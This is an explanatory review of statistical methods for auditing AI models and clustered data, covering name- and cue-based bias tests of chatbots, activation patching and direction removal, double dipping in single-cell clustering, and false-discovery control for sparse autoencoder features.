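GPT-4o compared GPT-4o-mini's responses for a female name and a male name in 100,000 chats. It judged that the response for the female name used more general and layman-friendly language 53% of the time, and that the response for the male name used more technical terms 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With this many pairs, chance typically moves such a figure by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the differences are real but small. In stories, users with female names got female main characters more often, which some users might welcome.

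The method has no separate holdout set, since the proposed differences come from the same chats that GPT-4o later labels. This matters less than it would in a small dataset, because even 1,000 rounds of proposals would use at most 7,000 of the 100,000 chats. Most of the evidence for each difference therefore comes from chats that were not used to propose it.

The descriptions of the differences are less certain, because GPT-4o's labels for traits such as simple language correlated only weakly with people's. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o labels the two sets of responses differently, but a person reading them might not describe the difference the same way.

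### Are the answers equally good?

Differences in accuracy matter more than differences in tone. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's responses to 100,000 random chats on accuracy, completeness, clarity and six other criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between female and male names and by at most 0.15% between races. None of these differences was statistically significant.

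This is good evidence against a general drop in quality for some names, but it does not rule out a large drop on a few tasks. If one group's answers were 0.4 points worse on 1% of requests and equal on the rest, the overall average would fall by 0.004 points, which is less than 0.1% of a typical rating between 4 and 5. GPT-4o also rated accuracy from its own knowledge, so it could miss errors it would have made itself.

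### A later test on GPT-5.5

OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a newer version with over 600 prompts. A user gives a typically male or female name in the first message and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1, and its result was within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

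The result is hard to compare with the 2024 rates. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown high rates of bias, then divided the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. This set would miss any stereotypes that newer models show on other prompts, and the right divisor may differ between models. GPT-4o still does the rating, and the test covers only gender.

### Cues other than names

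People also reveal things about themselves through what they write. *Implicit personalization* occurs when a model adapts its response to indirect cues about a user's identity.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether political views change ChatGPT's answers. They gave ChatGPT opinions on abortion, gun rights, diversity programs and vaccination typical of US Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more when given the Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more when given the Democratic ones.

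In one version of the test, the researchers typed political opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions, so the two personas differed only in those opinions. In the other, they had to get ChatGPT to store the opinions in its memory. This took long discussions that differed between personas, so any difference in the responses could have come from the discussions as well as from the opinions. The study is small and qualitative, so it illustrates the kinds of difference that can arise but doesn't measure how common they are.

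*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) describes a larger test with more control over the conversations. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations, each with five user messages. In the cued versions, every user message contained a cue such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a playground game. The neutral version had filler unrelated to any group in place of the cues. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

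The nine cue conditions were Black, Asian and white; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4), which are much smaller than the leading chatbots. To remove randomness, they had each model always output its most likely next word.

They measured changes in the recommendations in two ways. The first was the distance between lists of films, based on embeddings of the films' plot summaries. The second was the share of the five films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the group in question, minus the same share for the neutral conversation. A human annotator agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's tags for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

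At least one measure changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. The researchers did not correct for multiple testing, but with two tests per combination at the 5% level, chance alone would produce only about four such combinations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models.

White cues had no significant effect on any model. With 50 pairs, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The models may also have treated the user in the neutral conversation as white, in which case adding white cues would change little. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, asked 18 other language models to guess the traits of people who had asked ordinary questions, such as what to know before a cruise. When those models guessed race,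 with Black and white as the options, they nearly always chose white.

### Measuring the change inside the model

Yan and colleagues also wanted to find where in the model the cues had their effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the request, just before the model starts to answer. The *activation contrast* at a given layer is

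ΔA = A(cued conversation) − A(neutral conversation)

Its normalized size is its length as a vector, divided by the length of the activations for the request alone:

s = ‖ΔA‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

If the contrast has length 5 and the activations for the request alone have length 20, *s* is 0.25. Dividing the two lengths makes layers comparable, because some layers produce much larger activations than others.

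To choose which layers to measure, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a cued conversation and saved one layer's activations. They then ran it on the matching neutral conversation, replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones. If the layer carries the effect of the cue, the model should respond as it does to the cued conversation.

They measured this from the model's probabilities for the first word, or part of a word, in its answer. If the probabilities for the cued and neutral conversations are 0.20 apart on a standard measure of distance, and patching the layer reduces the distance to 0.05, the layer has recovered about 75% of the effect. The researchers averaged this score over the conversations in which the cue made the most difference, then used the ten layers with the highest averages.

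Each pair of conversations then gave a value of *s* and a value for the change in recommendations. For Black cues, the correlation between these two values ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models on plot distance, and from 0.72 to 0.85 on tagged films. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama. For white cues, which had no significant effect on the films, no correlation was above 0.34.

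The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each model, so the many strong correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. But 0.87 is the largest of 80 correlations, each based on 50 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, even before accounting for the choice of the largest correlation.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the model has inferred the user's race. Any change to a conversation has to alter the model's activations before it can alter the answer, so comparing a conversation about cooking with one about sport might produce a similar correlation. The researchers acknowledge that they can attribute the effect to the cues, but not specifically to the demographic information the cues carry.

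### When a conversation contains two kinds of cue

Real users give several cues at once. Yan and colleagues wrote conversations with two cues for one attribute, such as race, and two for another, such as gender. They compared these with conversations in which neutral filler replaced one of the two sets of cues. On the three models they analysed, the plot distance for the combined cues was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate distances.

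Part of this shortfall could come from the measure, because rewording a conversation can change the recommendations even without a demographic cue. Suppose rewording alone adds 0.10 to the distance, and each of two sets of cues adds another 0.10. Each set on its own would give a distance of 0.20, for a sum of 0.40. A conversation with both sets would have a distance of 0.30, because it includes the effect of rewording only once. That would be a 25% shortfall even though the effects of the cues add up exactly.

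The tagged films give some support to this explanation. In a test that does allow for the neutral result, only 3 of 180 comparisons on these films departed significantly from simple addition after correction.

They also tested whether one attribute changes the effect of another. On Llama, switching from white to Black cues raised the share of films tagged for race by 26 percentage points when the user also gave female cues, but by only 10 points with male cues. Of 405 such comparisons, 12 were significant after correction, none on Mistral or Qwen3 8B. An auditor who tests race and gender separately would miss these cases, but they appear uncommon in these models.

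### Why reading an attribute does not show that the model uses it

Earlier researchers often looked for demographic information inside models by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's activations. If a probe can predict that a user is a child, the activations contain information related to age, but the model may not use that information to choose its answer. Activations also reflect the conversation's topic, so a probe could identify children from talk of playground games even if the model would recommend the same films to everyone.

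Asking a model directly to guess people's traits has a similar weakness, because it does not show whether the model makes such guesses in ordinary conversations or acts on them. When Panda and colleagues told models to guess traits from people's questions, GPT-4.1 did so for almost every question, while GPT-5 mostly declined.

Removing the information is a stronger test, because a change in the answer then shows that the answer depended on what was removed. Yan and colleagues averaged the activation contrasts for an attribute to get a single activation direction, *v*, scaled to a length of 1. While the model wrote its answer, they changed its activations, *h*, at a few layers:

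h′ = h − α (v · h) v

Here *v · h* is the size of the activations' component along the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. A strength of 1 removes that component exactly. A strength of 5, the highest the researchers used, reverses the component and makes it four times as large. Results at that strength therefore come from pushing the model away from the attribute as well as from removing information about it.

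The table shows the change in the share of films tagged for the removed attribute, in percentage points, for three of the strongest results.

| Model and removed attribute | Other attribute cued | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, race | Age | −5.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, race | Gender | −1.9 | −9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, gender | Race | −0.9 | −16.9 |

Both Qwen results at strength 1 are statistically significant. As a control, the researchers disturbed the activations by the same amount in a random direction, and the share of films tagged for race did not fall. This is good evidence that Qwen3 8B's recommendations depend on something in the race direction. The Mistral result at strength 1 is not significant, so the large effect at strength 5 is weak evidence of what Mistral normally uses.

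Exact removal significantly reduced the share of films tagged for the removed attribute in three of the 18 combinations of model, removed attribute and other attribute. When the researchers chose the most effective strength for each combination, removal did so in seven. In three of those seven, the share tagged for the other attribute did not change. In another, removing race from Qwen3 8B also reduced the share tagged for age by about 10 points.

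The researchers also compared removal with telling the model to ignore demographics. Removal usually had the larger effect on plot distance, by up to 9.2 times on Qwen3 8B. Results for the tagged films were more mixed. On Llama, the instruction reduced films tagged for gender or age by 5 to 8 points, while removal did not reduce them.

Removing the direction does not establish what it represents. A Kwanzaa celebration is a topic as well as a cue about race, so the direction may partly represent an interest in Black culture. Removing it could then reduce the number of related films even if the model never inferred the user's race. If removing a direction has no effect on the output, that is also weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute, since other directions may contain the same information. The researchers did not test whether a probe could still predict the attribute after the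 removal.

### What matched pairs can miss

A matched pair can show that a cue changes a response, but someone still has to judge whether the change is harmful. A child who gets children's films is probably better served than one who gets the same list as an adult, and a user who mentions Kwanzaa may welcome films about Black culture. Yan and colleagues warn that removing the age direction could take away useful adaptation along with stereotypes. They measure how much the recommended films change and which group the films are associated with, but not whether users would prefer the changed recommendations.

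The results also depend on the cues. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from a list of cues that earlier research had linked to each group, so they are more stereotyped than most real chats. Every user message in the five-message version contains a cue, while a real user might give one in an hour. The effect varied with the request. On Llama, the correlation for female cues was 0.66 for films tagged as female, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

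The design is more flexible than a proxy in one respect, because an auditor can state the user's group in the profile when a name would not reveal it. Eloundou and colleagues tried this with profiles for users who were non-binary, Hindu, Jewish or Muslim, or who had a hearing or visual impairment. They compared each with a profile that said only that the user lived in Canada. The profile of a woman produced the highest rate of harmful stereotypes.

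A more basic limit of matched pairs is that they hold the request fixed, while real groups ask different things and write in different ways. Suppose users ask about two subjects, and a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about the first and 80% of questions about the second, whatever the user's name. If 80% of one group's questions are about the first subject and 80% of another group's are about the second, the groups get correct answers 92% and 83% of the time. Swapping names would reveal no difference, because the nine-point gap comes entirely from what people ask.

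Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such gaps. An auditor can vary writing style instead of names. A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Yan and colleagues, did this and found that dialect alone led language models to suggest harsher criminal sentences and less prestigious jobs. But to measure how well a chatbot serves its users, an auditor has to compare the quality of answers to real requests. That again requires group labels, a proxy or some way to discover the subgroups.

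## Cell types and the error of testing clusters on their own data

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of thousands of cells. The counts show which genes are active, but not each cell's type. Biologists therefore cluster the cells by gene activity, test which genes differ between the clusters, and use those *marker genes* to decide which cell type each cluster represents. An auditor who clusters a model's inputs and then asks what distinguishes the clusters faces the same statistical problem.

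In statistics, *double dipping* means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about this to the 1940s. Seurat, a popular program for analysing single cells, warns users to treat its p-values with caution for this reason. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) notes that a survey of single-cell data science listed the problem among the field's eleven "grand challenges".

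### One group that looks like two

Suppose the activity of one gene in 100 cells of the same type follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we split the cells at zero, the two halves will average about +0.80 and −0.80, each with a standard deviation of about 0.60. The standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so a t-test gives a t-statistic of about 13 and a p-value below 10^−20, even though all the cells are of the same type.

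The t-test assumes that whoever formed the groups did not look at the values. A t of 13 would then almost never occur, but splitting one normal distribution at zero produces it nearly every time. More data makes the false evidence stronger, since t would be about 132 with 10,000 cells. The finding would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 genes.

Real analyses cluster on many genes at once, but the problem remains. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes, all with the same distribution, and used k-means to split the cells into two clusters. All five genes had small p-values for a difference between the clusters.

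### When a holdout set works

Splitting the sample does not solve this problem. If we draw 100 new cells and assign them to the two groups using the cutoff from the first 100, the new cells above zero will again average about +0.80 and those below it about −0.80, so t will still be about 13. Gao and colleagues clustered one part of the data in each of 2,000 simulated datasets, assigned the rest to the nearest clusters, and found the same failure.

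Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a difference between clusters can refer to the particular cells in them, to regions defined by a fixed rule, or to underlying types. The test on new cells correctly assesses whether the regions differ, but biologists care about whether there are different types. Cells above zero have higher values than cells below it in any sample, so a difference between those two regions is not evidence of two cell types.

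A holdout set does work for an outcome that played no part in forming the clusters. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of cells, whatever the gene's value. We split the cells at a gene value of zero, assign new cells by the same rule, and compare the model's error rates in the two groups. The expected rate is 10% in both groups because the rule uses only the gene's value, which is unrelated to the errors. A standard test is therefore valid.

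If the error rates differ in the holdout set, the finding is useful even if the clusters are arbitrary. For example, a model might gradually become less accurate as images get blurrier. Splitting the images at medium blur would reveal a real performance gap, even though the images don't fall into distinct types.

The rule that assigns new examples to clusters must not use the outcome or anything that helps determine it. The X-ray clusters failed this condition because they were built partly on the model's predictions. The auditor also has to choose the number of clusters and the comparisons before opening the holdout set. Bi and colleagues warn that an independent sample may not correct for choosing a claim from many candidates.

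*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) compared these approaches in a simulation of subgroup effects on an outcome. Some methods estimated the effects from 500 new people, while others reused data from the 1,000 people in whom they had found the subgroups. Reusing the data worked poorly for methods that did not shrink the estimated effects.

By the same logic, biologists can cluster cells using half the genes and test the other half. Neufeld and colleagues show that this gives valid p-values when the genes vary independently, but it is unsatisfactory in practice because biologists want to test every gene against the same clusters. The remedies below try to make that possible.

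### Comparing only with data that give the same clusters

*Selective inference* reuses the data but changes what the observed difference is compared with. Gao and colleagues calculate how often a difference at least this large would occur by chance among datasets that produce the same two clusters. They find these datasets by moving the clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, and working out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. The p-value is then

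p = P(φ ≥ d | φ ∈ S)

Here *d* is the observed distance between the cluster averages, φ (phi) is the distance chance would produce between two groups of those sizes, and S is the set of distances at which the same clusters appear.

For the 100 cells, if we know that the standard deviation is 1, chance differences between the averages of two groups of 50 have a standard deviation of 0.2. The observed difference of 1.6 is eight times that, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But in a sample of 100, the value closest to zero is typically about 0.0125 from it. If we push the halves together by a total of 0.025, that value crosses zero and the groups change. We should therefore compare 1.6 only with chance differences above 1.575. About 37% of those are at least 1.6, so the p-value is about 0.37.

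One test of the method on real data used 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, split into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10^−307 for all three pairs of clusters, while the method gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On a mixture of three cell types, the method's p-values were all below 10^−27, so it could still detect large real differences.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means. In 3,000 simulated datasets without clusters, its test kept the false positive rate at the chosen level, while the ordinary test exceeded it. Chen and Witten also split 1,000 memory T cells into five clusters. All five were distinct under the ordinary test, even after correction for multiple testing, but the selective test showed no significant differences between them.

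Both tests compare all the genes at once, but biologists need to test genes individually to find marker genes. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) makes this possible for k-means and hierarchical clustering.

These methods assume that the data are normally distributed with a known covariance, which researchers have to estimate in practice. Taking logs is a standard step for gene counts, but Neufeld and colleagues found that the test by Gao and colleagues did not control false positives on log-transformed Poisson counts.

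The methods can also miss real differences, especially when the observed distance is close to the smallest one that would produce the same clusters. In penguin data, Gao and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species and looked clearly separate.

Each clustering algorithm also needs its own calculation of S. Bi and colleagues note that exact results for k-means or hierarchical clustering do not automatically apply to the graph-based methods common in single-cell work, which involve many other data-dependent choices. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) makes the approach more flexible by adding randomness to the clustering itself, which gives valid p-values for hierarchical clustering with any measure of distance between clusters.

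### Splitting each count into two

*Count splitting*, the method Neufeld and colleagues propose, divides the data for each cell rather than the cells themselves. If a gene has a count of 10 in a cell, a fair coin toss assigns each of the ten molecules to a training table or a test table, so six might go to the training table and four to the test table. The biologist clusters the cells using the training table, then tests the genes using the test table. Every cell appears in both tables, so the biologist doesn't need to assign new cells to clusters.

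If the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent. Once the cell's average activity is known, learning that the training count is six doesn't help predict the test count. In simulations with 2,700 cells and 2,000 genes, count splitting kept the false positive rate at the chosen level for the 90% of genes that did not truly differ. However, splitting the counts lowers power. With an even split, the variance of the estimated difference roughly doubles, and the clusters may be less accurate because they come from half the molecules.

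The independence holds only for Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. Gene counts often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. For a standard model of overdispersed counts (the negative binomial), the formula in the paper simplifies for an even split to

correlation between the two parts = r / (r + 2)

where 1 + *r* is the ratio of the variance to the mean. If the variance is 1.1 times the mean, the correlation is about 0.05 and the p-values are nearly correct. If it is twice the mean, the correlation is 0.33, and if it is 11 times the mean, the correlation is 0.83 and count splitting is little better than double dipping. In the researchers' data on developing heart cells, most estimates of *r* were below 1.

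*Data thinning* extends the idea to other distributions. For a normally distributed value X with variance σ², we can draw random noise W with variance σ²/4 and use X/2 + W for clustering and X/2 − W for testing. The noise cancels the correlation between the two parts, so they are independent. If we split the 100 cells at zero using the first part, the second part will average about zero in both groups.

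This works only if we know σ², the variance of the noise around each cell's true value. The overall variance is too large if the data contain real clusters, and estimating the variance within clusters requires knowing the clusters. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that the method prevents false positives only if the two parts are independent.

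### Comparing with synthetic data that have one cell type

A third approach is to run the whole analysis on artificial data without clusters and see what results it produces. ClusterDE, the version in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has four steps.

1. **Generate a synthetic dataset.** A simulator creates the same number of cells and genes as in the real data, and preserves each gene's mean and variance and the correlations between genes. All the synthetic cells belong to one type.
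2. **Cluster both datasets.** The biologist uses the same algorithm on the real and synthetic cells.
3. **Test every gene in both datasets.** Each gene gets a score for how strongly it differs between clusters, usually the negative logarithm of its p-value.
4. **Subtract the synthetic score from the real one.** The method reports genes for which the difference exceeds a cutoff.

The cutoff relies on symmetry. For a gene that does not mark a cell type, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so we can estimate how many genes with large positive differences are not markers by counting the genes with large negative ones. If 100 genes have differences above +3 and four have differences below −3, about four of the 100 are probably not markers. Knockoffs, which the next section covers, use a similar idea.

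ClusterDE was tested on 200 simulated datasets, each containing a single cell type, so every reported gene was a false finding. With a target false discovery rate of 5%, Seurat's ordinary analysis had an actual rate of 100% with each of the five statistical tests used. ClusterDE stayed below 5% with three of the tests but had rates of 28% and 16% with the other two, for which count splitting had rates of 68% and 100%.

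An earlier version of the study, *ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023), also used real cells from five pure cell lines, each of which should contain only one type. ClusterDE reported no genes in 22 of the 25 combinations of cell line and statistical test, while the other methods reported thousands. The researchers made the Wilcoxon test the default partly because ClusterDE reported no genes with it in any of the five lines, so new cell lines would give a fairer estimate of how well that default works.

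The synthetic data must reproduce whatever causes the false findings. Shuffling each gene's values across cells is simpler, but it destroys the correlations between genes, and it controlled false findings less well in Song and colleagues' simulations. Correlations make false findings occur in groups. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* warns that an analysis can produce many significant results even when none are true. It recommends checking how many significant results appear in negative-control data.

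DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to decide how many clusters to keep. In *Artificial variables help to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA sequencing*, they add artificial genes to the data to guard against dividing cells into too many types.

### What counts as a false finding

Song and colleagues attribute count splitting's high error rates to correlations between genes, which they say the method's original tests did not include. But the disagreement is partly about what counts as an error.

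Suppose cells of one type vary continuously in how strongly they respond to an infection, and the response involves 50 genes. Clustering the training counts would separate strong responders from weak ones. The test counts would show the same difference, because the cells really differ in those 50 genes. Count splitting would detect the genes, and measuring the same cells again would confirm the result.

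Song and colleagues count these genes as false findings because they do not mark a distinct cell type. They argue that if clusters did not have to be distinct, biologists could keep dividing cells into ever finer groups and call each one a type. Their standard makes sense for naming cell types, but an auditor who wants to know whether a difference will reappear in new data may prefer the other standard, and should state which one the audit uses.

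### Neural network activations

Most of this work clusters the measured data directly. Auditors often cluster the values inside a neural network instead, which makes it harder to work out which datasets would produce the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) solves this for networks that are linear within each of many regions of their input. The method moves the inputs as Gao and colleagues did, and tracks where they enter a new region or k-means changes a cluster.

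Tests of the method used 1,500 immune cells and 1,000 genes at a time, with three clusters. The table shows how many genes differed significantly between each pair of clusters at the 5% level.

| Cells | Pair of clusters | Ordinary test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory T cells only | First and second | 507 | 34 |
| | First and third | 426 | 99 |
| | Second and third | 717 | 78 |
| Three cell types | First and second | 668 | 639 |
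| | First and third | 452 | 279 |
| | Second and third | 732 | 699 |

With 1,000 genes and no real differences, a valid test at this level would flag about 50 genes on average. The selective test's three counts for memory T cells are close to that, though two are higher. The excess could reflect real variation among these cells, correlated genes or data that do not fit the method's assumptions. Mizui and colleagues did not correct for the number of genes tested, so a biologist could not treat all 34 to 99 flagged genes as findings.

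The method requires a network trained on other data and then left unchanged. An auditor can meet this condition by using inputs that were not in the model's training set. The method also requires the inputs to be normally distributed with a known covariance, which is harder to satisfy. In simulations, the false positive rate stayed near 5% when the researchers estimated the variance, but sometimes exceeded 5% when the noise was not normal.

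Images can require a lot of preparation. To apply their k-means test to handwritten digits, Chen and Witten first had to add random noise to every pixel, because pixels near the border never varied. They then had to transform the images to remove correlations between pixels.

The method also tests the network's inputs, such as genes, so an auditor could use it to test which genes differ between two clusters of activations, but not which activations differ. The other remedies do not automatically extend to activations. Activations are not counts, so the guarantee for Poisson data does not apply, and data thinning would require knowing the distribution of their noise. A synthetic comparison would need a simulator that reproduces the correlations between activations but not any clusters, whereas ClusterDE's simulator models gene activity.

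## Thousands of internal features: which differences are real?

Most clustering algorithms put each input into a single group. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead finds thousands of overlapping properties, such as "discusses hostages" or "contains a sports score", and each property can define a subgroup. With this many subgroups, chance alone will produce some large performance gaps, so an auditor has to work out which ones are real.

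### From activations to subgroups

An SAE is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations for each token (a word or part of a word) from a few components:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is the direction the SAE has learned for one feature, and *z* is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the rebuilt list as accurate as possible while keeping most values of *z* at zero. To keep them at zero, some SAEs penalize the total size of the values, and others allow only the *k* largest to be nonzero. Nobody specifies what the features should represent, so this step needs no labels.

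Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their SAE turned the 768 activations for each token into 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active at once. An article belongs to a feature's subgroup if the feature is active on at least one of the article's tokens. Their tool, SAEfarer, shows a confusion table for each subgroup and can rank the subgroups by error rate. It revealed, for example, a feature associated with science and technology articles that the model misclassified as business.

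The ranking helps a person choose what to look at, but it is not a statistical test, and Kerrigan and colleagues describe no correction for the number of features. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of articles regardless of their features. Among 1,000 features that are each active on 20 articles, about 11 would still have an error rate of 30% or more by chance.

A classifier's internal features may also reflect its predictions, as the X-ray clusters did. An auditor can check for this by comparing each subgroup with other articles that received the same prediction.

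### Different training runs give different features

The features also depend on the random seed, which sets the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs tend to be more consistent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the SAE had 512 features, compared with 54.5% when it had 32,768.

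Feature stability also depends on sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SAEs with 8,192 features trained on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. A feature counted as stable if both of the other training runs contained a feature with a similar direction. With 64 features active at a time, 64% were stable, compared with 56% at 128 active features and 3% at 256.

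Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation than to meaning. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided the region differently.

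An unstable feature can still mark a subgroup with a real performance gap. A holdout set would confirm the gap, because the auditor would apply the same SAE to the new inputs. But a second auditor who trained another SAE might miss that subgroup. This matters most for small subgroups, since rarer features tend to be less stable.

Stable features are more reassuring. Lim and colleagues matched them across runs and found that the two versions of each feature were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. They also predicted stability from six simple statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869, so an auditor may not need to train several SAEs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report how stable their features are.

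### Comparing features with knockoff copies

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called *knockoffs* to decide which features are linked to an outcome, in this case whether a film review sentence was positive or negative. An auditor could use the model's errors as the outcome instead. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 features, then kept the 512 features with the highest average activation.

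A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that the researcher creates without using the outcome. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original. Suppose feature B is linked to sentiment, and feature A appears linked to sentiment only because it correlates with B. A's knockoff correlates with B just as strongly, so it looks as predictive as A. But B's knockoff looks less predictive than B because it lacks B's own link to sentiment.

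Enkhbayar built all 512 knockoffs together from the features' covariance matrix, Σ:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + ULᵀ, where LLᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

X holds the original features (after subtracting their averages), X̃ holds the knockoffs, and U is random noise. S is a diagonal matrix with the same number, *s*, in every diagonal position. For a single feature with a variance of 1, the formula becomes

x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) · u

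The knockoff also has a variance of 1, and its correlation with the original is 1 − *s*. A larger *s* makes the two easier to tell apart, which increases power. In this version, from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), *s* has to be small if any feature is nearly a combination of the others.

The next step is to fit one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 originals and knockoffs. The statistic for feature *j* compares the sizes of its two coefficients:

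Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

As in ClusterDE, the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The method uses the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where *q* is the target false discovery rate. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or below, since (1 + 11) / 129 is 9.3% and one more would have taken the ratio over 10%.

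### Does the 10% guarantee hold?

The guarantee requires the exact joint distribution of the features. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) showed that errors in estimating this distribution can raise the false discovery rate in proportion to their size. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian (normal) approximation, which fits SAE features poorly. A feature that is active on 5% of sentences is exactly zero on the other 95%, while its Gaussian knockoff is almost never zero and is often negative.

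In *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), irrelevant features that correlated with relevant ones looked important. Valid knockoffs of these features looked equally important, so the two cancelled out. But when the researchers made knockoffs by fitting a single Gaussian to data that did not follow one, the knockoffs looked unimportant, so the irrelevant features were selected and the actual false discovery rate was about 56%. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) includes an example closer to SAE features, with sparse variables that are only weakly correlated but strongly dependent in other ways. Knockoffs that matched only the covariances failed to control the false discovery rate there too.

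We can't infer the false discovery rate among Enkhbayar's 129 features from these results, but they mean that 10% is a target rather than an established upper limit. One way to check whether the method meets that target would be to create artificial outcomes from a few randomly chosen SAE features, as *Knockoffs for the mass* did with other data, and count how many irrelevant features the method selects, but Enkhbayar reports no such test.

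Choosing the 512 most active features did not involve the sentiment labels, so it should not create false findings. But it left out more than 98% of the SAE's features. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this could miss rare but important features, which an auditor would need to find small subgroups.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the examined features are noise or spurious correlations. The method can't establish this, because it may have lacked the statistical power to detect some real links. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511. If two features both mark Spanish reviews, neither adds much once the other is known, but a model that fails on Spanish reviews would have a performance gap in the subgroups defined by both features.

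The other supporting evidence is weak. Enkhbayar reports a large standardized difference in W (1.79) between selected and rejected features. But the features were selected by a threshold on W, which would produce a large difference in any data. Comparing the top quarter of values from a normal distribution with the rest would give about 2.7 by the same formula.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to fit the classifier. The figure is given in the text for a classifier that uses all the features and knockoffs, but in a caption for one that uses only the selected features. In either case, high accuracy would show that the features together predict sentiment, but not that 90% of the selected features are real.

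### Allowing a few false findings

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025; revised September 2026) presents a method that doesn't require modeling how the features are distributed. It records only whether each feature is active anywhere in a text, as 1 or 0. It then tests each feature separately, for example to see whether the feature is more common in one set of texts than in another. An auditor could compare texts that a model got wrong with those it got right.

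In Carlson's example, 100 of 10,000 features truly differ, and about 83% of the findings from uncorrected tests at the 5% level would be false. Carlson's method controls the *k-familywise error rate* (k-FWER), the probability of making *k* or more false findings. When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary familywise error rate.

To set the threshold for *k* = 5, the method repeatedly simulates the test statistics that chance alone would produce, keeping the correlations between features. It records the fifth-largest statistic each time and uses the value that only 5% of these exceed. The probability of five or more false findings is therefore at most about 5%. The threshold is lower than the one for the ordinary familywise error rate, which is based on the largest statistic, so the method has more power.

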